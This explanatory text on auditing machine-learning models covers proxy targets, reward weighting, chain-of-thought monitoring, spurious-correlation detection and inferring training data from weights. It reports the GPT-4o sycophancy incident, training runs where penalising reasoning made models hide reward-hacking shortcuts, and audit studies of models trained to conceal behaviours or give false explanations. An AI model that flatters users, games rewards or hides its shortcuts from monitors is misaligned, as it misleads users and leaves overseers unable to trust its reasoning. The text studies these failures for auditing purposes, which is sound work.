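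The same formula would be a good model if a hospital used it to plan its budget. The fault lies in treating predicted spending as a measure of illness, so SHAP would produce the same numbers in both uses.

One pair of patients proves little, since Beth's spending may have been unusually low that year. The investigator needs to know whether patients like Beth consistently cost less than equally ill patients like Ann. If they do, she can work out how much sicker patients like Beth must be to reach the cut-off. Each further condition adds 300 + 0.8 × 1,125 = $1,200 to the predicted cost if it adds $1,125 to a patient's yearly spending. With three conditions, patients like Ann have a predicted cost of $6,400, which is below the cut-off. They pass it with four conditions, while patients like Beth need five.

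*Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses a similar example to argue that an explanation highlighting past healthcare costs might not reveal why an algorithm underestimates one group's risk. The attribution is still worth running, since it takes little effort and an expert who saw spending at the top of the list might well suspect the proxy. But she would already have to know two facts that the attribution doesn't provide: that the programme is meant to find ill patients, not expensive ones, and that some groups receive less care than others for the same illness.

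She would also find it hard to confirm her suspicion from the attribution alone. Ill patients tend to spend more, so a model trained to predict illness might rank past spending highly too, and she would then suspect a sound model as much as a faulty one.

According to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that health spending is lower for Black patients than for other patients with the same needs. Yet when the Society of Actuaries, a professional body, evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted costs. These specialists already knew, without an attribution, that costs were involved.

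### When the target is a reward

Much of a language model's fine-tuning targets a reward because there is no recorded outcome to predict. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published principles, and whether users like it. Each signal is a proxy, and an investigator needs to know which signals were used and how they were weighted.

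Suppose a user shares a weak business plan. Careful reviewers score a candid response 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users rate them 0.5 and 0.9. If the reward gives the reviewers' scores a weight of 0.7 and users' ratings 0.3, the candid response earns 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 and the flattering one 0.69. If the weight on users' ratings rises to 0.4 and the reviewers' falls to 0.6, the rewards are 0.68 and 0.72, so training favours flattery. The order changes when the weight on users' ratings passes one-third, even though the scores and ratings stay the same.

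Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in April 2025. On 25 April, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm and began restoring the previous version the next day.

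In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account published on 2 May, it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed, though each change had looked beneficial on its own.

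OpenAI's tests before the launch show the danger of checking a proxy against a measure too similar to it. The company tried the update on a small number of users and judged the results partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These users seemed to like it, but approval ratings cannot show whether a model has learned to seek approval too eagerly. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process and released the update because the users had responded well.

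A more independent measure would have been whether the model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, or praises a poor essay more warmly when the user claims to have written it. An investigator with access to the reward signals could also compare responses that earned equal rewards. If the responses that agree with the user contain more errors than those that disagree, the reward favors agreement enough to offset the loss of accuracy.

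Users could see the sycophancy, but they needed OpenAI to tell them about the new signal. They also have to take the diagnosis, which OpenAI called an early assessment, partly on trust, because OpenAI gave neither the weights nor the results of a training run without the users' ratings.

### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is cheating. This reasoning resembles the model's own explanation of its answer, but how far anyone should trust it depends on what the developers rewarded during training.

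*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without properly doing the task, such as writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have looked like progress to anyone who read only the reasoning.

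According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26% over the same training. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts grew in line with those signs, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

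Google also had a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to stop mentioning them in the other run. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to Gemini 4 Argon. But it shows that a reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a model's reasoning if she doesn't know which text the penalty covered.

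Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed the reasoning of its model Claude Mythos Preview to the training signal in around 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second independent incident of its kind at the company. ("CoT" is short for chain of thought, the model's written reasoning.) Redwood warns that observers might miss misbehaviour as a result, or see it and wrongly believe that it was unintentional. Later models could partly inherit the problem if developers use the affected reasoning to start their training. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on reading the model's reasoning, which limits the damage to that report's conclusions.

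These errors also make it harder to identify the target. A developer can sincerely but wrongly state that it does not penalise a model's reasoning. The investigator should therefore ask for the company's policy and for the training run's configuration and logs, which record what each reward signal was actually computed from.

### Published intentions and actual rewards

Some developers publish long statements of how their models should behave. The best known is OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company calls its "public description of how we want our models to behave". In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version, reorganised around five values, the first of which is being faithful to what people intend. The Model Spec is good evidence about the real aim, but it does not identify the reward used in training.

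The GPT-4o update shows how far a model's training can diverge from the developer's published guidelines for its behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy at the time, but the company still trained and released a sycophantic model. A reader who treated the Model Spec as a description of the training would have wrongly concluded that the training discouraged sycophancy.

According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, OpenAI said that its models did not yet fully reflect the updated Spec and that it was exploring new training methods to instill the Spec's principles in them.

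OpenAI lists agreement with the Model Spec among the things it considers when it defines reward signals. But someone has to turn the text into ratings, and the text leaves room for choice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a mostly favourable review, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that several principles already settle many of the new examples, so the examples give little guidance on difficult cases. Two teams could follow the same document and reward different responses in those cases.

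To find out how a published aim was turned into a reward, an investigator should ask which signals the developer used to rate the model's responses, how much weight each had, which parts of the output each covered, and what changed since the previous version. She should also compare the dates of the document and the model, because a Model Spec published in October cannot have guided the training of a model that OpenAI finished in September, even if both are current when she investigates.

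## Looking for a flaw in the training data that nobody has named

A model can predict the right target for the wrong reason. Suppose a hospital's arthritis clinic prints a small tag on its knee X-rays. A model trained on the hospital's images may learn to rely on the tag, because most patients at that clinic have arthritis. The tag is a spurious signal, an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. An engineer who receives this model and correct explanations of its outputs does not know to look for a tag, since the flaw could just as well be a background or a scanner setting.

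Products on the market can have such flaws. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) examined a melanoma-recognition network approved as a medical device in Europe. Surgical ink on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores and led to more false alarms on harmless moles, according to Healio's *Avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019), a medical news report. If doctors mostly mark the moles that worry them, ink will predict melanoma in any collection of their photographs.

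### Why explanations looked sufficient

The best-known early success comes from *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier called the animal a wolf whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. The researchers showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with LIME's. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

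Researchers call such models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people around it. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues also used explanations to expose models of this kind, and explanations seemed able to solve the problem.

But the ten photographs in the wolf experiment included a husky on snow and a wolf without snow, and the model misclassified both. Almost half of the students suspected the snow before they saw any explanation. Someone who does not already suspect the snow has no reason to choose photographs like these two.

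### Planting flaws on purpose

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods on flaws they had planted in the training data. They trained models to sort hand X-rays into five stages of growth, grade knee X-rays for arthritis, and identify ten dog breeds from photographs. They added a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. For example, they put the tag on the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

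They then checked whether each model had learned the signal by computing its spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model assigned to a class other than the one with the planted signal, added the signal, and measured the fraction that switched to that class. They treated a model as defective if its score was above 0.85, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

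Three measures compare the explanations of defective and sound models.

| Measure | Explanations compared | Meaning of a high value |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal | The defective model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal one that highlights only the signal | The method finds a signal that the user already suspects |
| Cause for concern | Both models' explanations of a clean image | The method is unlikely to alert a user who has only clean images |
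| False alarm | Both models' explanations of an image with the signal | The method may wrongly implicate a sound model |

The researchers tested four feature attribution methods, each of which produces a map of the pixels that matter most. All four start from the gradient, which describes how quickly the output changes as each pixel changes. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a black image to the real one, and Guided Backprop discards negative contributions. The similarity of two maps is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Adebayo and colleagues describe values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the hand X-rays:

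| Method | Known signal (tag) | Cause for concern (tag) | False alarm (tag) | Known signal (blur) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.13 |

The maps highlighted the tag fairly well when the image contained one, but they mostly missed the blur. They also highlighted the tag for sound models, which did not use it. Across the three tasks, the similarity between the maps for sound models and the ideal map for a defective model ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. A bright patch over a tag is therefore weak evidence that the model relies on it.

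The concept method, TCAV, measures how strongly a class's score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the defective and sound models looked alike. TCAV did raise fewer false alarms.

The third type of method ranks training images by their influence on an output. For a tagged X-ray, a defective model's most influential images included more tagged ones, so a user could find the flaw if she chose a tagged X-ray and noticed the pattern. But a common quality check for these rankings is the share of top images that belong to the correct class. Defective models did better on this check than sound ones, so it would have falsely reassured a user who relied on it.

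### Two hundred users

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the others no warning. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
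|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating of a defective model from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, but people did not reject it. Those who saw influential training images also gave the sound model a 3, so their caution did not help them tell the two apart. Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the defective model. This may be because TCAV names and scores the suspected signal, whereas users of the other methods have to spot it in pictures.

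### Maps that differ without showing why

The cause-for-concern values for the tag seem to conflict with this pessimistic result. For three of the four attribution methods, they were only 0.32 to 0.42 across the three tasks. The defective and sound models therefore produced quite different maps even for clean images, which should help a user notice a problem.

In practice, the user has one model and no sound copy to compare it with. Even if she had both, she could not conclude from a darker patch over the wrist on one map that the training images carried a tag. She would also need to know how much difference between maps is normal, since two sound models that differ only in their random seed might produce different ones.

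Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) criticised these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They created a perfect attribution method and one that produced only noise, then tested both on simple drawn shapes. The cause-for-concern value was 0.991 for the perfect method and 0.996 for the noise. The known-signal value was 1.000 for the perfect method and still 0.965 for the noise. The measures may work better on X-rays, but a single value is hard to interpret without a baseline.

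Cardozo and colleagues replaced the human user with a classifier. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 60 models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Explanation | Accuracy on flat shapes | Accuracy on 3D shapes |
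|---|---|---|
| Attribution maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training images | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

On the 3D shapes, the classifier was right at least 98% of the time, even on attribution maps from clean images of unrelated classes, where people could see nothing wrong. The maps therefore contain far more information about the flaw than users can extract.

This does not refute Adebayo and colleagues, because the classifier had learned from 140 models labeled as defective or not, all made with the same planted signal, and their users had no such training. Somebody had to think of the flaw before building those models. A developer who can easily retrain a model could use this approach to check for a suspected flaw, but it is little help to an investigator who has only one model and no particular flaw in mind.

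### Hidden rules in language models

Language models add a complication because they can describe their own reasons, truthfully or not. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model to answer yes or no to inputs with ten named fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of the fields. They trained a third of the copies to explain their true rule and a third to give a confident explanation based on irrelevant fields. The rest were not trained to explain their answers.

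An AI agent received a copy's answers to ten inputs, usually with the output of one tool, and produced a guess at the rule behind them. A second AI model then used that guess to predict the copy's answers to 90 other inputs. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Added to the ten answers | No training in explaining | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
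| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradient attribution | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when its answers were truthful but was worse than useless when they were not, and an investigator usually does not know whether they are. Relevance patching, a refined form of attribution, was more dependable, but it added only four to six percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

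Zhong and colleagues traced the difference to what the tools' scores depend on. Relevance patching scores depended strongly on whether a field was part of the hidden rule. Scores from the logit lens, which reads a model's provisional predictions from its middle layers, depended mostly on which field was being scored, whether or not the rule used it. A tool can therefore describe the input accurately without showing what the model does with it.

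When the rules used four fields, even relevance patching reached only 61%, not far above guessing. The researchers also had an AI agent try to improve the method, and it gained one or two points after 78 experiments over about 25 hours.

Real models may be harder or easier to investigate than a small model with an artificial rule. But an investigator looking for an unnamed flaw has no list of candidates, whereas Pando's agent had a list of ten fields, at least one of which had to matter.

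In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) removed the list. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An AI agent investigated each version and succeeded if any of its ten guesses was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, which used a helper model to write many varied passages for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internals did less well, and one that tried to steer the model towards honesty lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

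Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent called them too rarely, could not separate the evidence from noise, or never turned it into a hypothesis. The people in Adebayo and colleagues' study may have had similar trouble, since they saw relevant evidence without knowing what it was evidence of.

### Finding candidates automatically

Recent methods try to supply the missing list of candidate flaws. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A language model read training examples without their labels and proposed 625 surface patterns, each written as code that can search for it in any text. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten that scored best in statistical tests, had a language model rewrite sentences to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and measured how the classifier's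 output changed.

In one pattern, the two sentences shared more than two words. Removing this pattern lowered the probability of "follows" by an average of 15 percentage points. The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, but RoBERTa, trained on the same data, relied on only six, so a model does not always learn a flaw that is in its training data.

One pattern pairs "always" or a similar word in the first sentence with "never" or a similar word in the second. It multiplied the odds of a contradiction by ten in the data, yet it failed the test for both classifiers. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a classifier does not necessarily rely on a strong correlation. But removing the pattern lowered the output by 7.4 points on average, as much as removing some of the patterns that passed. The pattern occurred in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too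 few examples.

Work on audio gives more reason for optimism. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes a method that looks for recurring concepts in explanations. The researchers planted five signals, and the classifiers learned four of them. The method described three of those four clearly and the fourth, wind, only as a continuous sound. It raised no false alarms. Attribution alone is less reliable. In *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025), researchers planted coughs in recordings of emotional speech. The explanations located the coughs well, but in one example the explanation for a model without the flaw also gave the cough some importance.

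Internal features can also suggest a possible flaw that nobody had thought of. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a feature that predicted whether a person or an AI wrote a text, but responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation. A person still had to decide that punctuation was a poor basis for the label. However, *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) warns that sparse autoencoders often fail on data unlike their training data, and that finding spurious signals remains a major challenge.

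Other methods need some outside knowledge of what should matter. Kang (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, removes pieces of an image one at a time and checks whether the influential ones lie outside the object. This could find snow behind a wolf but might miss ink drawn across a mole, which lies on the object. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search for features that a model relies on but that rarely accompany the class in unbiased data, so someone has to know what unbiased data look like. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes how to recover a spurious signal from the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's parameters. The method works only under certain assumptions, and an expert has to judge whether the result is really spurious.

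### Inserting and removing a suspected signal

Confirming a suspected flaw is easier than discovering one from an explanation, so the investigator should start with how people collected the data. She should ask who produced each example, where and with what equipment, and what those people did differently once they suspected the answer. For example, *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* mentions the risk that doctors had outlined the more suspicious-looking melanomas in its photographs. Good documentation of the dataset would answer many of these questions.

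She should also test the model on data from another source. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a text classifier that scored 94.0% on its standard test but 57.3% on a separate set of texts about religion. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% and 69.0% on the same two tests. A drop as large as the first classifier's is a sign of trouble, even if nobody can yet name the cause.

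For each signal on her list, she then edits the input and measures the change in the output. Suppose the knee model's training data contain 1,000 tagged X-rays from the arthritis clinic, 800 of which show arthritis, and 1,000 untagged X-rays from elsewhere, 200 of which do. A model that predicted arthritis from the tag alone would be right in 800 + 800 = 1,600 of 2,000 cases, or 80%.

The investigator pastes the tag onto 200 untagged X-rays that the model does not flag for arthritis and erases it from 200 tagged X-rays that the model does flag. As controls, she makes edits of the same size that do not involve the tag.

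| Edit | Decisions that change, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Paste the tag | 130 | 65% |
| Paste a blank patch in the same place | 8 | 4% |
| Erase the tag | 90 | 45% |
| Erase a patch of background elsewhere | 6 | 3% |

Pasting the tag changes the model's decision 61 percentage points more often than pasting a blank patch. The margin of error on the 65% is about 7 points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Erasing the tag has a smaller effect, perhaps because many of the flagged knees do have arthritis and the model can detect it without the tag.

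The spurious score is 0.65, which falls between the two cut-offs that Adebayo and colleagues chose to separate clearly defective models from clearly sound ones. A real model can easily score in that range. This model is still unsafe to use at a hospital that tags every X-ray, because it would flag many healthy knees.

The test can miss a signal that always occurs alongside another. If the clinic's X-rays are also darker than the rest, erasing the tag may change little because the model can still use the darkness. She should therefore remove the signals both separately and together, though the joint effect does not show how much each contributes. She should also record the change in every output, since a tag that raises the score for severe arthritis may not affect the score for mild arthritis.

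Some signals are hard to remove cleanly. Sharpening a blurred background means inventing detail that the camera never recorded, so adding blur to sharp images is the better test. Rewriting a text may accidentally change its meaning. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their edits and found that 94 preserved the correct label.

If none of the edits changes the output, the investigator has ruled out only the signals she tested, and only in the form she tested them. She should publish her list of signals with the result, so that someone who knows the clinic better can add to it.

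## Inferring the training data from the finished model

The engineer with the knee model could ask the arthritis clinic about its tags, but people who download a language model often have nobody to ask, because many companies publish a model's parameters without its training data. Recent experiments show that investigators can still learn about the data from the parameters, even though different datasets can produce the same parameters. This holds at least for fine-tuning data, when investigators have something suitable to compare the model with.

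Suppose the bank fine-tunes an open language model to answer customers' questions and publishes the new parameters but not the data. An investigator could try five kinds of method to infer the data.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | The models before and after fine-tuning | The subject of the fine-tuning data | The data cover many subjects |
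| Data approximation | Both models and a large collection of text | A substitute dataset | The collection holds nothing suitable |
| Mixture recovery | Both models and samples from every candidate source | Each source's share | A source is missing from the list |
| Membership inference | The item, the model's probabilities and, ideally, a similar model trained without the item | A score for an item or a collection | There are no comparable items known to be outside the data |
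| Training data attribution | The model and its training data | A ranking of training examples | The developer withholds the data |

### Subtracting the base model

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found a simple way to read the subject of fine-tuning data from a model's internals. They ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they recorded both models' activations in the middle layer, subtracted one from the other and averaged over the passages:

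d_j = average of (h_j in the fine-tuned model − h_j in the base model)

Here h_j is the activation at token j. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each passage, so d_j mainly reflects what fine-tuning added regardless of the text.

The researchers translated d_j into words in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that makes the model name whatever an activation represents, and they added an enlarged copy of it to the activations while the fine-tuned model answered everyday requests. For a model that had learned invented facts about baking cakes, the first method returned words such as "culinary". With the second, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with a cake recipe.

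They tested the method on 33 models fine-tuned for the purpose, built on seven systems with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had learned false facts, while others had learned to give harmful advice or hide a secret word. An AI agent investigated each model and described the aim of its fine-tuning, and a second AI model graded the description.

| The agent's evidence | Broad aim right | Specific details right |
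|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and five questions to the models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Fifty questions and no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

Access to the differences between the fine-tuned model and its immediate predecessor made the agent more than twice as successful at identifying the broad aim and over 30 times as successful at identifying the details. The agent did about as well when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with an earlier ancestor, from before the developer's own chat training, so an investigator may not need the immediate predecessor.

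Fine-tuning leaves a clear trace of its data mainly when that data is narrow. If every example concerns cakes, the model can reduce its error by always representing cakes, even when it processes a news article. When the researchers removed this constant signal, the models got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Adding one ordinary passage for every ten fine-tuning examples already weakened the trace considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent identified more than the broad subject, judging by average grades, although some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat fine-tuning, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

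If the bank used only letters about overdue loans, the method would probably reveal this. But if it mixed the letters with ordinary text, the investigator might find nothing, so finding nothing would not show that the bank had used no letters. A developer who wants to hide a dataset can easily dilute it in this way.

### A dataset that does the same job

Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, tried to find actual texts that could replace the missing data. Their method searches a large public collection. The fine-tuned model first labels each text, for example as sports news. The method then calculates how training on that text would move the base model's parameters, and compares this movement u(x) with the movement that fine-tuning actually caused:

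match = u(x) · (θ_fine-tuned − θ_base)

The match is large when the two movements are large and point the same way. Choosing texts by match alone gave poor results because the texts were too alike, so the method adds texts one at a time, taking into account those already chosen. It also repeats the calculation at points on the straight line between the two models, using these points in place of the checkpoints the developer did not publish.

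In one test, the fine-tuned model sorted news into four topics. The researchers selected 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and trained a new model on them. It classified 80.1% of the news correctly, compared with 65.6% for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88.3% for one trained on the original training data. The selected passages therefore closed almost two-thirds of the gap between the random passages and the original data, although none of them came from that data.

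The selected passages hardly resembled the true data, however. Their measured distance from it was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for random passages. In a separate check, the distance fell to 0.685 when the researchers replaced every selected text with a true one. The contrast between performance and resemblance was sharper for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 3.31 after training on random documents, 2.30 after training on selected ones and 2.01 after training on the true data. Yet the selected documents were barely closer to the true data than the random ones were, with distances of 1.329 and 1.331.

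As with the one-weight model, different datasets can have much the same effect in training. A substitute dataset could help the investigator build a model that behaves like the bank's, but a customer could not use it to show that the bank had trained on her letters.

The selected passages can also be a poor substitute for the true data. When the task had 14 topics instead of four, they gave 59.9% accuracy, against 88.0% for the true data. When the collection consisted of film reviews, accuracy on this task fell to 11.3%. If the collection contains the true data, the method's selection tends to move closer to them as their share of the collection grows, but its output doesn't identify which texts are the true ones.

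### Estimating the shares of known sources

An investigator who already has a list of possible sources can ask how much each contributed. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, used the same straight line between the base model and the fine-tuned model. They placed 15 artificial checkpoints along it:

θ_t = (1 − α_t) × θ_base + α_t × θ_fine-tuned

The number α_t rises from near 0 to near 1. At each checkpoint, they scored sample texts from every source:

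m = −g · v / ‖v‖, where v = θ_fine-tuned − θ_t

Here g is the gradient for the text, so −g is the direction in which training on it would push the parameters, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5. A text that pushes the parameters by (2, 1) scores (6 + 4) / 5 = 2, and one that pushes them by (−1, 2) scores (−3 + 8) / 5 = 1, so the first text would have moved the model further in the direction it actually went. The method averages the scores for each source and converts the averages into shares of the training data. The conversion is most accurate when it uses a small network trained on models whose mixtures are known.

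Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, on 40 known mixtures from each of four datasets. The average error in a source's share was 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2, compared with 0.154 for always guessing equal shares. These averages combine datasets with between three and ten sources, so they are hard to interpret. For the dataset with four sources, the errors were 0.031, 0.115 and 0.179. This invented example shows what errors of about that size mean:

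| | Source A | Source B | Source C | Source D | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True mixture | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% | |
| Estimate as good as BERT's | 54% | 23% | 18% | 5% | 3 points |
| Estimate as good as GPT-2's | 37% | 27% | 23% | 13% | 11.5 points |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 17.5 points |

The better estimate would support a claim that source A supplied about half the data or more. The weaker one still ranks the sources correctly, but it would not show that most of the data came from A.

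The "sources" in these experiments were the categories of a labelled dataset, such as news topics. Telling apart letters from two banks might be much harder. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so if the bank used a source that is not on the investigator's list, the method will attribute its contribution to the sources that are. Without the base model, the investigator cannot draw the line that the method starts from.

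A simpler approach, a form of membership inference, counts the sample texts that the model predicts much better after fine-tuning. Its average errors were larger than the new method's, at 0.063 for BERT and 0.141 for GPT-2, but it was more accurate on two of the four BERT datasets.

### Testing whether an item was in the data

Language models usually give a text a higher probability if they have trained on it. They also give high probabilities to simple or formulaic texts that they have never seen. Strong membership tests therefore compare the model with a reference model trained without the text:

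score = log p_model(text) − log p_reference(text)

The investigator concludes that the text was in the training data if its score is above a threshold. Researchers often summarise such tests by the AUC, the chance that a random training item scores higher than a random outside item. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. For supporting an accusation, it is more useful to know how many training items the test identifies when it wrongly flags only 1% of outside items.

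Early membership inference tests on large language models often did little better than guessing, perhaps only because good reference models take a lot of compute to train. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) removed this limitation by training over 4,000 reference models with up to about a billion parameters. When each model trained on its data once, as is common in large training runs, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was only 0.553 for the largest. Membership was easier to infer when data was repeated, and one small model's AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it trained twice on half as much data.

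*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment. The Allen Institute for AI had published the data, recipe and data order for its language model OLMo 2 1B. The researchers repeated the last 50 billion tokens of its main training, but replaced a tiny part of the data with new documents. They had paired candidate documents by type, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each of the 7,814 pairs, chosen at random. The institute's own model served as a nearly perfect reference because it was trained on the same data apart from the replaced part.

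Among documents inserted once, the AUC was 0.767, but the test detected only 3.8% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. In a collection of 100,000 documents, 200 of them from the training data, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag 998. With a separate threshold for each type of document, the test detected 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but 5.5% of scientific papers. Detection again rose sharply with repetition, to about 41% of papers inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times, though these figures rest on about 100 pairs each.

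A collection of documents is much easier to test than a single one. In each pair, the researchers subtracted the outside document's score from the inserted document's score. The difference averaged 0.0221 with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so the signal in one pair was about 0.7 standard deviations. Averaging 13 pairs makes the signal √13 times as strong, or about 2.6 standard errors above zero, which gives an 80% chance of detecting the collection at the usual 5% significance level. Fine-tuning OLMo into a chat model with the full official procedure left 89% of the average difference.

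Thirteen documents are enough only with an excellent reference model and well-matched outside documents. The researchers needed 87 pairs when they used an earlier published checkpoint as the reference. Poorly matched documents are a worse problem because adding more data does not fix it. The new model had also become better at predicting scientific papers it had not trained on, because it had trained on similar ones. When the researchers compared 13 of these papers with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

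### Why a high score is not proof

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that these attacks cannot give convincing evidence that a developer trained a commercial model on a particular text. The text's owner must show that the model would rarely behave as it does if the text had not been in its data. To do so, she would have to train similar models on the same data without her text, but she does not know what the data were and could not afford the training.

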